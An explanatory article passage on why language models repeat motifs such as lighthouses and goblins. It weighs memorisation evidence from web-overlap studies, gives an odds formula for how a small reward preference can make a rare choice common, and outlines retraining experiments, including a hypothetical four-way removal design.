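The researchers compared the models' writing with short stories, film reviews and simple explanations that people had posted after the models' training data ended. The typical person's writing had no overlap with the web text in any category, while the typical overlap for models was as high as 7.5 per cent. Human film reviews averaged over 7 per cent, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with the web text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site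 and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

In another comparison, models writing news articles overlapped with the web text almost twice as much for events before their training cut-off as for later ones. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but part of the difference could have another cause. Their web collection ended in March 2022, so it could contain other articles about the older events, with the same names and official titles, but none about events after that date. A journalist writing from scratch might therefore also have overlapped more with the collection when covering the older events.

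Copying is usually a weaker explanation for a motif in fiction. Expository writing overlapped with the web 3 to 10 times as much as creative writing, and half the stories written for prompts from Reddit contained no 50-character match at all. The title Claude uses most often has only 30 characters, and nearly every answer in the study contained a match of that length, so a match for the title alone would be weak evidence of copying. The lantern user would need to search for the whole sentence containing the lantern. A distinctive match of 100 characters or more would be good evidence of copying. Finding no match would be less informative, because the model may have trained on text that is missing from the search collection.

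Amplification needs no long passage. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning that also holds the model close to its starting point,

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

Here Δ is how much higher the reward is for stories with a lighthouse than for those without, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose 1 per cent of stories contain a lighthouse before training, which is odds of 1 to 99. If Δ is 0.46 and β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 99, and half the stories end up with a lighthouse. A slight but consistent preference can therefore make a rare choice common. Real training stops before it reaches this ideal result, but the calculation shows why a word's frequency in the training text is a poor guide to its frequency in the output.

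### Retraining with and without the suspected source

Both investigations found features of the training records that correlated with the motif. To test whether those features caused it, researchers have to change the training and keep everything else the same.

Researchers can also test a suspected source by adding it to the training data. The goblin case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to do this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They created training answers that always included the word "goblin" and used them to train copies of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Each copy was trained with a different system prompt and then tested under the others. Copies trained as "a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under many of the other prompts too. Copies trained with some other prompts mentioned goblins mostly under the prompt used in their training.

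The goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under the playful prompt, the closest to Nerdy, than the average under the other prompts, which could still have been as high as 38 per cent. In copies that had already learned about goblins without any added system prompt, the average gap for three later prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is unsurprising, but it shows how reusing generated text could have mattered at OpenAI. Once goblins appeared in examples without the Nerdy prompt, the training data no longer limited them to that prompt.

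The experiment shows that a habit taught under one system prompt can spread to others, but it can't establish that this happened in GPT-5.1. Zhao and colleagues trained models to imitate answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI trained much larger models with a reward that only tended to favour creatures.

The other kind of test removes the suspected source from the training data. With OLMo's published data, researchers could repeat the post-training without the stories that contain any of the 11 words. Removing any fiction might change how a model writes, so they would also need a comparison model, trained with those stories but without an equal number of others of similar length and type. If lighthouses became rare only in the first model, those stories were necessary for the habit. If lighthouses remained common in both, the motif might come from pretraining and recur because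 of its gentle tone. Another motif, such as windmills, could also replace lighthouses, so the researchers should measure repetition in general, as the Slop Ratio does for names.

OpenAI's repair comes close to a removal test, but it dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the examples at the same time. The filtering would probably reduce goblin mentions whatever their source. A clearer design would train four versions of one saved model. The hypothetical figures below are goblin mentions per 10,000 ordinary answers.

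| | Creature examples kept | Creature examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | 12 | 9 |
| Nerdy reward removed | 8 | 1 |

In this example, removing either source alone leaves most of the goblins, even though removing both nearly eliminates them. A developer who tried only one removal might wrongly conclude that the source wasn't a cause. Each version would need several training runs, since two runs on the same data can produce models with somewhat different habits. Those runs would be extremely expensive for a leading commercial model, so developers are more likely to try them on a small one, where a preference may not spread in the same way.
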